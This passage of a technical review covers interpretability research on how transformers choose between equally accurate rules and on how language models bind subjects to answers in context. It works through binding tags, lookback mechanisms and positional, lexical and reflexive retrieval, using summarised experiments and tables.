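The main result for each run is the share of up to 400 test documents that had a positive shift. Liao and Liang preferred this to the average shift because a few very large shifts can dominate an average. As a control, they swapped the counts for an item that the question was not about. In the main experiment, this moved the log-odds by no more than 0.015 in the median document, so editing a document has little effect in itself.

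### Equal accuracy, different rules

| Intended copies of the old value | Mean share of documents with a positive shift | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.479 | 0.098 | 0.977 |
| 5 | 0.768 | 0.175 | 0.997 |
| 8 | 0.858 | 0.432 | 1.000 |
| 12 | 0.962 | 0.570 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 0.879 | 0.469 | 1.000 |

On average, models followed rarity more when the training documents contained more copies of the old value, at least up to 12 copies. But in 13 of the 25 settings, the share differed by more than 0.3 between runs with different seeds. The widest gap was 0.879, in a setting with three copies and a distance of 4 to 12 statements, where the three runs had shares of 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977.

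The sampling error within a run was at most 0.025, so the first and third runs each gave a clear result, but in opposite directions. Someone who had trained only one of these models could not have discovered this disagreement by testing that model on more documents. Retraining with the same seed reproduced the training loss exactly, so numerical noise did not cause the difference between runs either.

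Liao and Liang attribute the disagreement to the training objective. Both rules give the right answer on every training document, so a model has the same loss whichever one it follows. Chance also decides which pair gets more attention in Huang and colleagues' one-layer model, but both outcomes solve that task equally well. Liao and Liang's two rules give different answers when the latest value is not the rarest. Perfect accuracy on the training distribution therefore does not show which rule a model will follow when the rules disagree.

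The shares make the models look more opposed than they are, because a share counts every shift equally, however small. In the run with a share of 0.098, the median shift was −0.024, which lowers the odds of the old value by about 2%. In the run with a share of 0.977, Liao and Liang split the documents by how many copies of the old value they contained. The two halves had median shifts of 0.87 and 1.49, which multiply the odds by about 2.4 and 4.4. Across all 75 finished models, the lowest median was −0.087, while some were above 5. The models therefore ranged from nearly ignoring the counts, as a model that goes by order should, to depending on them heavily.

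A positive shift also does not mean the model would answer "Oslo". If the probability of Oslo rises from 0.001 to 0.003 and that of Rome falls from 0.999 to 0.997, the shift is about 1.1, but the answer is still Rome.

The generator drops copies that do not fit in the document, so in the settings with three intended copies, between 8.5% and 31% of documents contain the old value only once. Each value then appears once, and only their order identifies the current one. A model that used counts alone would have to guess on those documents, which would limit its overall accuracy to between about 85% and 96%, depending on the setting. Every model in these settings exceeded 99.9%, so they could all use order, but they varied in how much counts also affected their answers.

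Ties could also help explain why models followed rarity less when there were few copies, since at most 2.5% of documents with 16 copies contain a tie. Among the settings with three copies, however, the share does not fall steadily as ties become more common. Another possible cause is that more copies leave room for fewer items. When Liao and Liang reduced the number of items in one eight-copy setting by shortening the documents, the shares rose from 0.45–0.76 to 0.95–0.99.

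The evidence is mixed on whether longer training would have narrowed the gaps between runs. Doubling the length of the training schedule with the same seed raised the share from 0.35 to 0.91 in one setting but barely changed it in another. In the three settings where the gaps were widest, they did not shrink over the second half of training.

### A positional shortcut comes first

Before they learned to look up values, some models copied whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end. The question takes four tokens and so does each statement. Counting back from the end, a model passes the question, then the statements after the update, then a separator, and reaches the current value. If D statements follow the update, the value is at position

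4D + 6

With D equal to 1, 2 or 3, the value is 10, 14 or 18 tokens from the end. A model that always copies the token 14 tokens from the end is right one time in three without using the question. If n distances are equally likely, this shortcut is right at most 1/n of the time, which is 33% for three distances and 5.9% for the seventeen distances from 8 to 24.

The shortcut was easiest to see in five extra runs with only two copies of the old value. Four of these runs never learned retrieval. Two of those four had three possible distances, and both levelled off at 32.5%, just below the maximum the shortcut can reach. To check that these two models were not looking up values, Liao and Liang tested whether they could predict the value in a statement that repeated an earlier one, which requires finding the earlier statement about the same item. The models succeeded on at most 0.2% of these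 tokens. Another of the five runs learned neither the shortcut nor retrieval, and Liao and Liang have no explanation for it.

When retrieval did appear, it appeared abruptly. In the main experiment, accuracy on repeated values rose from below 5% to above 99% between two consecutive checks. On average, retrieval appeared much sooner with more copies. With three copies, the averages for the three seeds were 4,220, 5,500 and 6,100 training steps. With five copies they were between 1,740 and 2,660, with eight between 740 and 1,180, and with 12 or 16 around 400.

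The data thus largely determined when retrieval appeared, but not which rule the model used afterwards. The timing was predictable only on average. In one setting with three copies, retrieval formed after 3,400 steps with one seed and 9,600 with another.

Wu and colleagues also found that their variable-assignment model went through the same phases at similar times with six seeds. The first-line shortcut that the model kept worked only near the standard program length, which all the test programs had. On programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, accuracy dropped sharply when the answer was on the first line.

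### Testing for a rule too early

Swapping the counts gives misleading results while a model still relies on the shortcut. At the last check before retrieval appeared, 32 of the 75 runs had a positive shift on fewer than 20% of documents. These models could not yet look up values, so they could not compare two values for the same item, even though their results resemble those of a majority rule, in which repeating a value makes it more likely.

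The example document suggests how this can happen. The value 14 tokens from the end is the third "Oslo" in the original and "Rome" in the edited version. A model that always copies from that position switches from Oslo to Rome, which gives a negative shift without any counting. Liao and Liang suggest this explanation but could not confirm it, because they did not know which position each model copied from.

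Low accuracy would be a warning in these cases, but the result can also change after accuracy reaches 100%. One run passed the test on repeated values at step 5,000. Its share of positive shifts was 0.23 at step 6,000, 0.36 at step 8,000, 0.34 at step 10,000 and 0.86 at step 12,000. Accuracy on the task was 100% at all four of these steps, so a researcher who tested the model at step 6,000 would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who tested it at step 12,000.

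### How far the result reaches

Liao and Liang made the two rules agree on purpose. They trained no models for comparison on documents where the latest value is sometimes not the rarest, a gap they name as an open problem, so they could not show that the disagreement between seeds disappears when the data favour one rule. They also tried to measure directly whether the loss was flat in the direction that trades one rule for the other, but the result was inconclusive. The loss was flat in that direction, but also in the directions for seven other behaviours, including two that the training data do constrain.

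The edited documents are also unlike anything in training, where the right answer appears at most once before the question. In the setting where the problem was largest, the models gave the two candidate values an average combined probability of only 0.59 after the edit. Some of the variation may reflect how the models react to unfamiliar input rather than a rule they apply consistently.

Other tasks show similar variation. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training strings were either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. All models reached at least 99% accuracy. On strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but improper nesting, changing only the initial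 weights or the order of the training data could shift the results by more than 90 percentage points.

The choice of rule also depended partly on architecture and training method, even though the data favoured neither rule. None of the 90 one-layer models learned the nesting rule, while only 2% of the two-layer models leaned towards counting. Weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, also affected the choice. Attention patterns on ordinary training strings helped to predict which rule a model had learned. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a head that tracked nesting rejected most of the improperly nested strings. This suggests that examining a model's internals can sometimes show which rule it learned when its accuracy does not.

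Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to work out the order of objects after a series of rearrangements. Each model learned one of two methods, and which one varied between runs. An intermediate training task that encouraged or discouraged a particular shortcut could push models towards either method.

Cues that usually agree in ordinary text sometimes conflict, and these conflicts can train a model to favor one cue. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied such a case with models of 11.5 million parameters. After "Sue cried because", the name calls for "she", but "he" is more common in the training text overall. All nine models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories with many examples of pronouns matching names, still matched the pronoun to the name at the end of training. None of the models trained on web text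 did, although some had learned to earlier.

Those two collections differ in many ways, so Li and Sreedhar also changed the evidence for a single rule within TinyStories, replacing "an" with "a" before words that begin with a vowel. As the ratio of correct to incorrect examples fell, so did the models' accuracy:

| Correct examples per incorrect one | Accuracy for three seeds |
|---|---|
| 23.4 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.96 |
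| 0.92 | 0.76, 0.69, 0.55 |
| 0.32 | 0.28, 0.13, 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

Runs with different seeds gave very similar results when the evidence was one-sided, but their results differed when it was mixed. This fits the idea that chance matters most when the data do not clearly favour one rule. But these rules concern grammar stored in the weights, not facts in a prompt. Adding evidence was also less effective than removing it. When Li and Sreedhar added examples of the "she" rule to the web text, at up to three times their density in TinyStories, the models did not reliably recover the rule.

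The corresponding experiment for Liao and Liang's task would add training documents in which the current value occurs several times and an old one only once. Choosing the rarest value would then raise the loss, so models should learn to rely on order. The number of such documents needed is unknown.

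## Interventions in language models: the tags that link a subject to its answer

Huang and colleagues' one-layer model links a subject to its answer by giving both the same attention weight, which works only for prompts with a fixed layout. Pretrained language models handle many layouts, and Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that they do so with binding IDs, abstract tags that carry no information about the subject or the answer. Each subject shares a tag with its answer, and different pairs have different tags. When a question names a subject, the model looks up the answer with the same tag.

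In the main task, the model is given a prompt in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and has to name Bob's city. This requires finding "Thailand" in the prompt and recalling "Bangkok" from its weights. Most of the experiments used two person-country pairs and LLaMA-30b, a 2023 model with about 30 billion parameters.

### Testing for tags

The hypothesis is that two functions describe everything that matters about a pair:

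activation at subject k = S(subject, k)

activation at answer k = A(answer, k)

Here k is the number of the pair. The activation at "France" would therefore depend only on the word and its tag, not on Alice.

One prediction is factorizability, meaning that researchers can replace one member of a pair without disturbing the rest. If they overwrite the activations at "France" with those at "Italy", the first answer in another prompt, Alice's city should become Rome and Bob's should still be Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt found this pattern for both subjects and answers. When they replaced Alice as well as France, the model gave the new answer for the new subject and assigned roughly equal probabilities to the candidates when asked about Alice.

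The other prediction is position independence. LLaMA applies token positions inside attention, so researchers can change an activation's apparent position without changing its content. Feng and Steinhardt moved the two subjects past each other until they had traded positions, then did the same with the two answers. If the model paired subjects with answers by position, this should have swapped its responses, but they hardly changed. Answers that moved to later positions became somewhat more likely, whichever subject the question named. The accuracies below correct for this preference.

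### Swapping the tags

Feng and Steinhardt then tested whether the two functions simply add a tag vector to a word vector. They could measure only the difference between two tags, not a tag by itself. Using 500 samples, they averaged the activations at second answers and subtracted the average at first answers. This cancels out the words and leaves the second tag minus the first. They did the same for subjects.

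Take the prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", and call the tags t1 and t2 and their difference d = t2 − t1. Adding d to the activation at "jam" gives jam + t1 + (t2 − t1) = jam + t2, which is Ann's tag. Subtracting d from "pie" gives pie + t1. The table shows what should happen to a question about Ann, along with the accuracies that Feng and Steinhardt measured in the capitals task. (In the real model, subjects and answers have different tag vectors, so each needs its own d.)

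| Tags swapped | Pete | Ann | jam | pie | Predicted answer for Ann | Measured accuracy, first and second subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | t1 | t2 | t1 | t2 | pie | 0.99, 1.00 |
| Answers | t1 | t2 | t2 | t1 | jam | 0.00, 0.03 |
| Subjects | t2 | t1 | t1 | t2 | jam | 0.00, 0.01 |
| Both | t2 | t1 | t2 | t1 | pie | 0.97, 0.99 |

Accuracy here compares only the two answers in the prompt, so a score of zero means the other pair's answer always ranked higher. The last row is the most convincing because the second swap undid the first. If the interventions had merely damaged the activations, doing both should have been worse than doing one. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or above.

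Feng and Steinhardt shifted every tag to the next pair in prompts with three pairs, and the answers usually moved accordingly. This worked in both the LLaMA and Pythia families, and better in larger models. Tags also transferred between tasks. They replaced the differences between tags in the capitals task with differences measured on other kinds of prompt. Accuracy was 0.80 with tags from sentences about food and 0.71 with tags from sentences about coloured shapes, compared with 0.88 with the task's own tags and about 0.3 without any. The model therefore seems to use much the same tags whatever the pairs are about.

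### How a bad tag could produce a wrong answer

Two tags can fail because they become too similar or because one overwrites the other. The following calculation is only an illustration. Each tag has length 1, an answer's score is 8 times the dot product of its tag with Ann's, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

| State of the tags | Score of "pie" | Score of "jam" | Probability of "pie" |
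|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles | 8 | 0 | 0.9997 |
| Similar (dot product 0.95) | 8 | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| Similar, with 0.8 of noise added to "jam" | 8 | 8.4 | 0.40 |
| Ann's tag overwritten with Pete's | 0 | 8 | 0.0003 |

Similar tags produce something close to a guess, because a small amount of noise that wouldn't affect well-separated tags is enough to put the wrong answer narrowly ahead. An overwritten tag produces a confident swap, because the matching step works correctly on the wrong input. Similar tags could also produce a confident swap if a later layer turned the narrow lead into a definite choice.

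Feng and Steinhardt's experiments support the first part of this account. In LLaMA-13b, they erased the difference between two tags and then added new ones. Accuracy was about 50% when the new tags were close together and consistently high when they were far apart. The tag swaps in the previous table show that a wrong tag is enough to produce the wrong answer. Neither result establishes that tags go wrong in this way without intervention.

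The closest evidence comes from a model that describes images. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, gave Qwen2-VL-7B a picture of coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them. To describe the remaining shape, the model first computed its position in the picture, then used that position as a tag to retrieve its colour and shape. When the objects shared colours and shapes, the tags were weaker and the model made more errors.

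Assouel and colleagues then replaced the activation at the last token with an average from pictures whose objects were easier to tell apart. In pictures with nine objects, accuracy rose from 0.89 to 0.94, about halfway to the 0.99 that the model reached on the easier pictures. With sixteen objects, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.79 on the easier pictures. This suggests that weak tags cause some of the errors. However, each average came from pictures with the missing object in the same place, so the intervention also supplied the right location, which may explain some of the improvement.

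### Tags that follow the order of mention

Feng and Steinhardt numbered the pairs from first to last, but did not determine whether the tags represent order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tags largely do. In their prompts, they listed seven objects in seven boxes, with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M, a map in Box H and so on, then asked what one box contained.

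They collected the activations at the box's name in the question and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction sorted the boxes by when the prompt first mentioned them. Moving the activation for Box Z one step along this direction changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Across many prompts, three steps made the fourth object the most common answer. However, each step did not always move the answer forward by one object. In the Box Z example, three steps gave "map" again and four gave "string", skipping the coat.

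Boxes mentioned later in a prompt usually also have later token positions, so Dai and colleagues separated the effects of order and position. In one test, they added filler words to the start of the prompt, which moved every box to a later position without changing the order. This had almost no effect on where the boxes fell along the direction. In another test, they repeated a dummy pair so that boxes at the same token position had different places in the order. The boxes were still arranged along the direction by order.

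This fits Feng and Steinhardt's position test, which moved activations only after the model had computed the tags. A tag can come from the order of the pairs and still work when its location changes.

However, the direction mainly represents order rather than binding. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the prompts to mention an apple and a box without putting one in the other, the positions of objects and boxes along the direction remained almost as strongly correlated as before. The model can use order to pair subjects with answers when both come in the same order. A sharper test would use a prompt where the orders differ, such as "Pete and Ann brought pie and jam, and the jam was Pete's".

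Position in a single order also cannot identify an answer when each subject has several. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used texts that gave each person's birthplace and current home. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations at the answers formed a grid, with the order of the people along one axis and the order of the relations along the other. In one text, Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The question paired Sean with Perm and then gave Jose, so the model had to infer from the example which of Jose's cities to return.

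In Llama3-8B, disturbing the activations along the two axes of the grid sharply lowered accuracy, while disturbances along random directions had little or no effect. Changing the relation coordinate at the example answer also raised the score of the same person's answer for the next relation. So in these models, the tag for "Berlin" has two parts, one for Jose and one for the relation. Tagging is harder in sentences where one word belongs to two pairs, a case that *Slot Machines* (2026) examines.

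### Looking up a tag, then a word

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced how the tags travel from the prompt to the answer. In one of its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what Bob or Carla believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person did not see it being filled. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 examples that it answered correctly.

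Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism a lookback. The model copies a tag to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside information that the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes where the model needs that information. An attention head then matches the pointer (the query) with the address (the key) and retrieves the information beside the address. An induction head also matches two positions, but it uses only one copy, stored at the word to be retrieved, and compares that copy with the repeated word itself.

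Answering a question about Bob and the bottle takes two lookbacks:

| Layers | Position | Information found there |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Bob" and "bottle" in the story | Their order tags, first person and first container |
| 33–38 | "beer" | Copies of those tags as an address, and beer's own tag, first drink |
| By 34 | Last position | Copies of the tags for the person and container in the question, as a pointer |
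| 34–52 | Last position | The tag "first drink", which the first lookback fetched |
| After 56 | Last position | The word "beer", which the second lookback fetched |

An interchange intervention provides the best evidence for the middle stage. The original question was about Carla's cup, which held coffee, the second drink. In the other story, Carla came first and her cup held tea. Copying the activation at the last position from that run into the original changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases when done after layer 56. In layers 34 to 52, it changed the answer to "beer", which was not the answer to either question. The activation at those layers must have represented "the first drink", which was tea in the other story and beer in the original.

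Another intervention tested whether the address and pointer come from the same source. Exchanging the tags at the people and containers in the story had little effect on the answer, because the model copied the new tags to both the address and the pointer, so they still matched. Keeping the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, made the model return the other drink. Feng and Steinhardt's table shows the same pattern, in which changing one side swaps the answers and changing both restores them.

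The two stages also suggest how a narrow lead could become a confident error. If the first lookback fetched "second drink" instead of "first drink", the second would retrieve "coffee" as reliably as it normally retrieves "beer". The study examined only correct answers, so it does not show that this happens. It also selected capable models, and only three of the 15 tested scored above 80% both on these stories and on stories where one character might watch the other.

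### One mechanism or several

All these accounts involve a tag that does not depend on the words in a pair, and changing the tag redirects the model to another answer in the prompt. In Feng and Steinhardt's account, the answer's position contains the tag of its pair, whereas in Prakash and colleagues' account it contains copies of other words' tags as well as its own, and the model needs two lookups instead of one. Feng and Steinhardt changed the activations in every layer at once, which would alter all these tags together, so their results fit either account.

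The accounts also differ on how closely a tag is tied to order. Dai and colleagues found a direction that sorts seven pairs by when the prompt mentions them, which suggests a close tie. But Feng and Steinhardt constructed tags that matched no pair in the list, and these worked as long as they were far enough apart. The matching step may therefore need only distinct tags, and order may just be a convenient way to create them.

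Models sometimes link a subject to its answer without a separate tag. Feng and Steinhardt found an example in a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, when the prompt listed labelled options such as "A: Positive" and "C: Negative" before the question. They copied activations from a prompt with the labels swapped, but only at the end of each option, where the text was identical in both prompts. The model's answers swapped almost completely. A tag for "first option" would have been the same in both prompts and changed nothing, so the end of the option must have held information about the label itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models use the content of the words as well as order to retrieve pairs from a list.

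### Which training data produce tags

Feng and Steinhardt noted that two unrelated model families had learned the same mechanism, which raises the question of whether the transformer architecture favours it. Li and Webb (2026) tested this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training models from scratch. In the binding part of their study, each prompt had five tokens. For example, the right answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" would be "tall". The actual tokens were arbitrary and their pairings changed from prompt to prompt, so the model could not learn fixed associations.

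To look for tags, Li and Webb averaged the activation at the last token over many prompts that asked about the first subject, and did the same for the second. On a test prompt, they subtracted one average from this activation and added the other. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then returned the other subject's answer. They computed the averages from half of the subjects and tested them on the other half, so the averages could not work by encoding particular names.

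| What varied | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Every token could be a subject or an answer | 100% |
| Every token had only one of these roles in training | 44% |
| Vocabulary of 5 | 23% |
| Larger vocabularies | At or near 100% |
| Transformer | 100% |
| Network without attention | 100% |

More varied training data made tags more likely. With a vocabulary of five, there are at most 800 different prompts (20 ordered pairs of subjects, 20 of answers and two questions), so a model could memorise them instead of learning a general method. The result for fixed roles is harder to interpret because Li and Webb may have measured flips on prompts with the roles reversed, as they did in their bias experiments. If so, some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar prompts and not from a lack of tags.

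The network without attention was a stack of feed-forward layers that received the whole prompt at once. Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main reason these mechanisms appear. For binding, they base this conclusion on two architectures. In the main part of the study, where models completed patterns such as ABA and ABB, three modified transformers also had average flip rates of about 90% or more.

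Model size and training time also affected when the mechanism appeared, so diversity was not the only influence. With a vocabulary of 50, a 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when it first solved the task and developed the mechanism only after much longer training. A two-layer transformer already had a flip rate of 96% when it solved the task.

A flip is also weaker evidence of binding than Feng and Steinhardt's full set of swaps. The two answers were always the second and fourth tokens, so a vector encoding "return the second token" would produce a flip without any tag on the answer. Li and Webb did find attention heads in the transformer that represented which pair the question was about, regardless of the words. They do not establish how the network without attention solves the task.

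*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) provides another sign that training data shape the mechanism. Models trained only on text linked items by position, while models trained on images and text transferred information about an object's colour to the word for its shape. The difference held across random seeds. Probes also found colour more easily at the shape words in Qwen models trained on images than in those trained only on text, although this does not establish that the models use it.

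### Beyond two or three pairs

With two pairs, there is only one wrong pair to choose, so a vector that meant "the other pair" would have the same effect as one that moved a specific tag. Feng and Steinhardt's tests with three pairs make the "other pair" explanation unlikely, and Dai and colleagues' tests with seven make it even less likely, but neither determines how many tags a model can keep distinct.

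The number of pairs a model can track with these tags is probably limited, because nearby tags are hard to distinguish. Adding pairs may crowd the tags together unless the model spreads them over a larger range or more directions. The skipped and repeated answers in the experiments with seven boxes suggest that neighbouring tags were already unevenly separated. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that retrieval by order becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists.

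The tests also used mostly short answers in regular sentences. When Feng and Steinhardt took tags from prompts with sentence-long biographies and applied them to the capitals task with three pairs, accuracy was 0.47, not far above the 0.33 expected by chance. It is therefore unclear whether the same tags that work for single words can keep longer descriptions apart.

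## Interventions in language models: why pairs in the middle of a list are confused

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how models use order in lists of up to 20 pairs. Models can reliably use order to find pairs at the beginning and end of a list, but in the middle it only narrows the answer to several neighbouring pairs. Models compensate with two other signals, which depend on the words themselves.

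### Three ways to find an answer

Suppose "Tim loves tea" is the fourth pair in a list and the question is "What does Tim love?" Just before the model retrieves the answer, the vector at the last position of the prompt can hold three kinds of information about where to find it.

| Mechanism | Information at the last position | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "Fourth pair" | The answer in the fourth pair |
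| Lexical | The queried word, "Tim" | The answer in the pair that contains "Tim" |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "tea" | The word "tea", wherever it is in the list |

"Positional" refers here to a pair's place in the list, not to its token position.

The reflexive mechanism is necessary because tokens can't attend to later tokens. In "Ann loves pie", no information about "pie" can reach "Ann", so an attention head that searches for "pie" cannot find "Ann". Instead, the model stores a pointer to "Ann" at the word "pie" in the list. To answer "Who loves pie?", it copies this pointer to the word "pie" in the question and then to the last position, where an attention head uses it to find "Ann".

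Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this route by blocking attention in Gemma-2-2B, which normally answered 98% of the questions correctly. When the answer came before the queried word, they stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence. Blocking this attention in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6%, so the reflexive signal has to come from the list. When the answer came after the queried word, they stopped the word in the question from attending to the answer. Accuracy was still 86% with this block in every layer, so the lexical signal can come from the question alone.

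### Making the mechanisms disagree

In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with interchange interventions on pairs of prompts like these:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Pair 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
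| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They copied the activation at the last position from the second run into the first. If this activation means "second pair", the model should answer "jam", which is in the second pair of the first prompt. If it means "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it is a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the activation has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

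Another possible explanation for the answer "pie" is that the model had already retrieved it in the second run and the researchers copied the finished answer. To test this, they replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which does not appear in the first. Copying a finished answer would still make the model answer "cod", but copying a pointer would not, because the first prompt has no "cod" to retrieve. At the layer used in the main experiments, the model did not answer "cod", so those experiments had copied a pointer rather than the answer. At the next layer, it did answer "cod".

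### Twenty pairs

The main experiments used lists of 20 pairs, though most of the tasks actually linked three items, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", and the question gave two of them. When the copied activation came from a question about the first or last pair, the model nearly always gave the answer at that position. For pairs in the middle, position explained only about 20% of the answers.

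Many of the other answers in the middle matched the lexical or reflexive mechanism. The lexical mechanism dominated when the answer was the last item in its group, the reflexive mechanism dominated when it was the first, and both contributed when it was in between. The remaining answers matched none of the three predictions, but they became rarer with distance from the position that the copied activation indicated. For example, an activation that indicated the tenth pair could produce the answer from the ninth or eleventh.

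Position became less reliable in the middle as the researchers lengthened the list from 3 pairs to 20. Longer lists also contain more text, so they padded the shorter lists with filler until all had the same length. The results hardly changed, so the number of pairs mattered more than the number of tokens. Probes trained on the model's activations could easily distinguish the first and last places, but the middle places overlapped, especially in longer lists. Attention also becomes more diluted as the number of pairs grows, but this does not explain why the model would mistakenly choose neighbouring pairs.

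The pattern appeared in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the tasks, and two did all ten. Varying the wording from pair to pair made no difference. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the test of position on Gemma-2-2B and also found that it worked well at the edges of the list and much less well in the middle.

These interventions do not show how often a model confuses neighbouring pairs in normal use. The wrong answers appeared because the researchers had made the three signals point to different answers. When position and either the lexical or the reflexive signal pointed to the same answer, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave that answer, even for pairs in the middle of the list.

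### A formula for the scores

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the results in a formula for the score of the answer in place i:

score(i) = P × Gaussian(i; centre p, width σ) + L (only if i = l) + R (only if i = r)

The positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate places p, l and r, with strengths P, L and R. The positional signal contributes a bell curve, and the other two contribute a single spike each. The curve's width σ depends on p, and in the fitted model it is greatest for places in the middle. A wider curve is also lower, because the area under it is fixed.

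The following example has five pairs and invented weights, with P = 10 and L = R = 2. The position signal always indicates pair 3, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

| Signals | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide curve (σ = 1.5), both spikes on pair 3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Wide curve, no spikes | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
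| Wide curve, lexical spike on pair 4, reflexive on pair 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Narrow curve (σ = 0.5), same spikes as in the row above | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The first row shows an ordinary prompt, where the spikes make up for the imprecise position signal. Without the spikes, pair 3 still has the highest probability, but its two neighbours have a higher combined probability. Gur-Arieh and colleagues created a similar situation by removing the words that the lexical or reflexive signal referred to. The model then relied on position instead, and its answers scattered around the indicated place.

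In the third row, a neighbouring pair gets the highest probability. The spikes on pairs 1 and 4 are equally high, but pair 4 gets almost three times the probability because it is closer to the centre of the curve. When the curve is narrow, as it is at the ends of a list, the same spikes have little effect.

To fit the real weights, the researchers ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r in a list of 20, and averaged the resulting probabilities. They used 70% of the combinations to fit the formula and tested it on half of the rest. Their measure of similarity is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B on the music task:

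| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Position as a spike instead of a curve | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical spike | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive spike | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position alone, as a spike | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
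| Equal probability for every pair | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

On average, the full formula scored 0.95, compared with 0.44 for position alone and 0.50 for a uniform guess. Position alone can score below a uniform guess because it puts all the probability on one pair, so it scores nothing when the model's output favours another. Removing the lexical spike made little difference when the answer came first, as expected if the model cannot use the lexical mechanism there. For Qwen2.5-7B, the full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on two tasks.

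A similarity of 0.95 describes averages over 150 runs, not the share of individual answers the formula predicts. A wide curve could come from uncertainty within each run or from confident answers that differ between runs. The formula adds the three signals, although the researchers observed that they interact. A lexical signal close to the place indicated by position had a stronger effect than one further away, and the position signal became weaker.

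### Filler text and the middle of long documents

Real documents seldom list facts one after another. To approximate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the pairs and repeated the interventions on Gemma-2-2B. The results changed little even when the filler made the text ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, while position and the scatter around it explained slightly more of the answers. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the position signal carried almost no information about the first half of the list, except for the first pair. It remained stronger in the second half.

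Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a weaker lexical signal and a noisier position signal might together explain why language models often recall information from the middle of long texts poorly, an effect called "lost in the middle". Their experiment does not test this directly, because it measured which answer the model gave after an intervention, not whether it made more mistakes about the middle without one. The explanation also fits the results imperfectly, since the position signal was weak throughout most of the first half, not only in the middle. The test with filler covered only one model and one task.

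Filler can cause errors. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave eight models a list of eight assignments and then asked about one of them. Median recall fell from 0.54 without filler to 0.20 with 256 tokens of unrelated text between the list and the question.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also examined which wrong answers seven models gave without any intervention. The queried pair's position in the list helped predict whether a model would fail, and models did better on earlier pairs. But the wrong answer came from a neighbouring pair no more often than expected by chance. This is the best evidence against treating confusion with neighbours as the usual form of error, but it does not clearly contradict that view, because these prompts had filler before the question, which may have removed the advantage of the last pairs. If filler widened the position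 curve enough, neighbours would have little advantage over more distant pairs, and errors would spread over the whole list. Comparing ordinary errors with and without filler in the same model would test this.

### When items move between boxes

In the prompts discussed so far, each pair stays the same throughout. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that first list the contents of seven boxes and then change them, with instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

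CodeLlama-13B gathered information about the queried box once the question identified it. The models did not seem to update a record of the boxes after each instruction, as a person might. Probes at CodeLlama-13B's last token detected whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance was about 50%. Probes for the location of every object in the prompt stayed below 30%, where chance was about 12%. Tang and colleagues also found no sign that later layers applied the instructions one at a time.

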